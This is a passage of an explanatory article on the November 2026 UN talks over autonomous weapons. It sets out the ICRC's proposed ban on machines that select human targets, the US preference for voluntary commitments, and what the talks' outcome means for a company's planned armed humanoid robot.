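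Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a clearer rule that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the others. The proposal would prohibit a Phantom that selected human targets itself but allow one whose operator chose each target. Foundation could still sell an armed robot under such a treaty, but Pathak would have to give up his emergency exception when the target was a person.

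The US government argues that automated weapons can make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians. Duncan reported that an American official at this year's talks said the group should not adopt a standard that "stigmatizes innovation". The objection has some force, because a blanket requirement for human control would rule out a machine even if tests showed that it made fewer mistakes than soldiers. But a treaty could allow such machines by setting a standard of proof, and nobody has yet produced that proof for an armed humanoid.

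The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. By November 2024, 58 countries had endorsed its 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration does not legally require countries to keep a person in the loop.

### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to consider a possible basis for an agreement, as *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) explained beforehand. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

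The UN talks on autonomous weapons ran into Saturday 21 November and ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Because the United States and Russia objected, the talks also left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

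Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically. The pessimistic view is more convincing because the parties set a date for finishing their work without agreeing that it should produce a treaty, and one country can still block them in 2028. Guterres leaves office at the end of December without the agreement he wanted.

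Foundation's planned weapons tests would therefore begin at least a year before the talks could produce any rules. Supporters of a ban could leave the consensus-based talks and write a treaty among themselves, as other governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty could discourage some countries from buying a Phantom that selects its own targets. The United States would be bound only if it joined, and it never joined the mine treaty.
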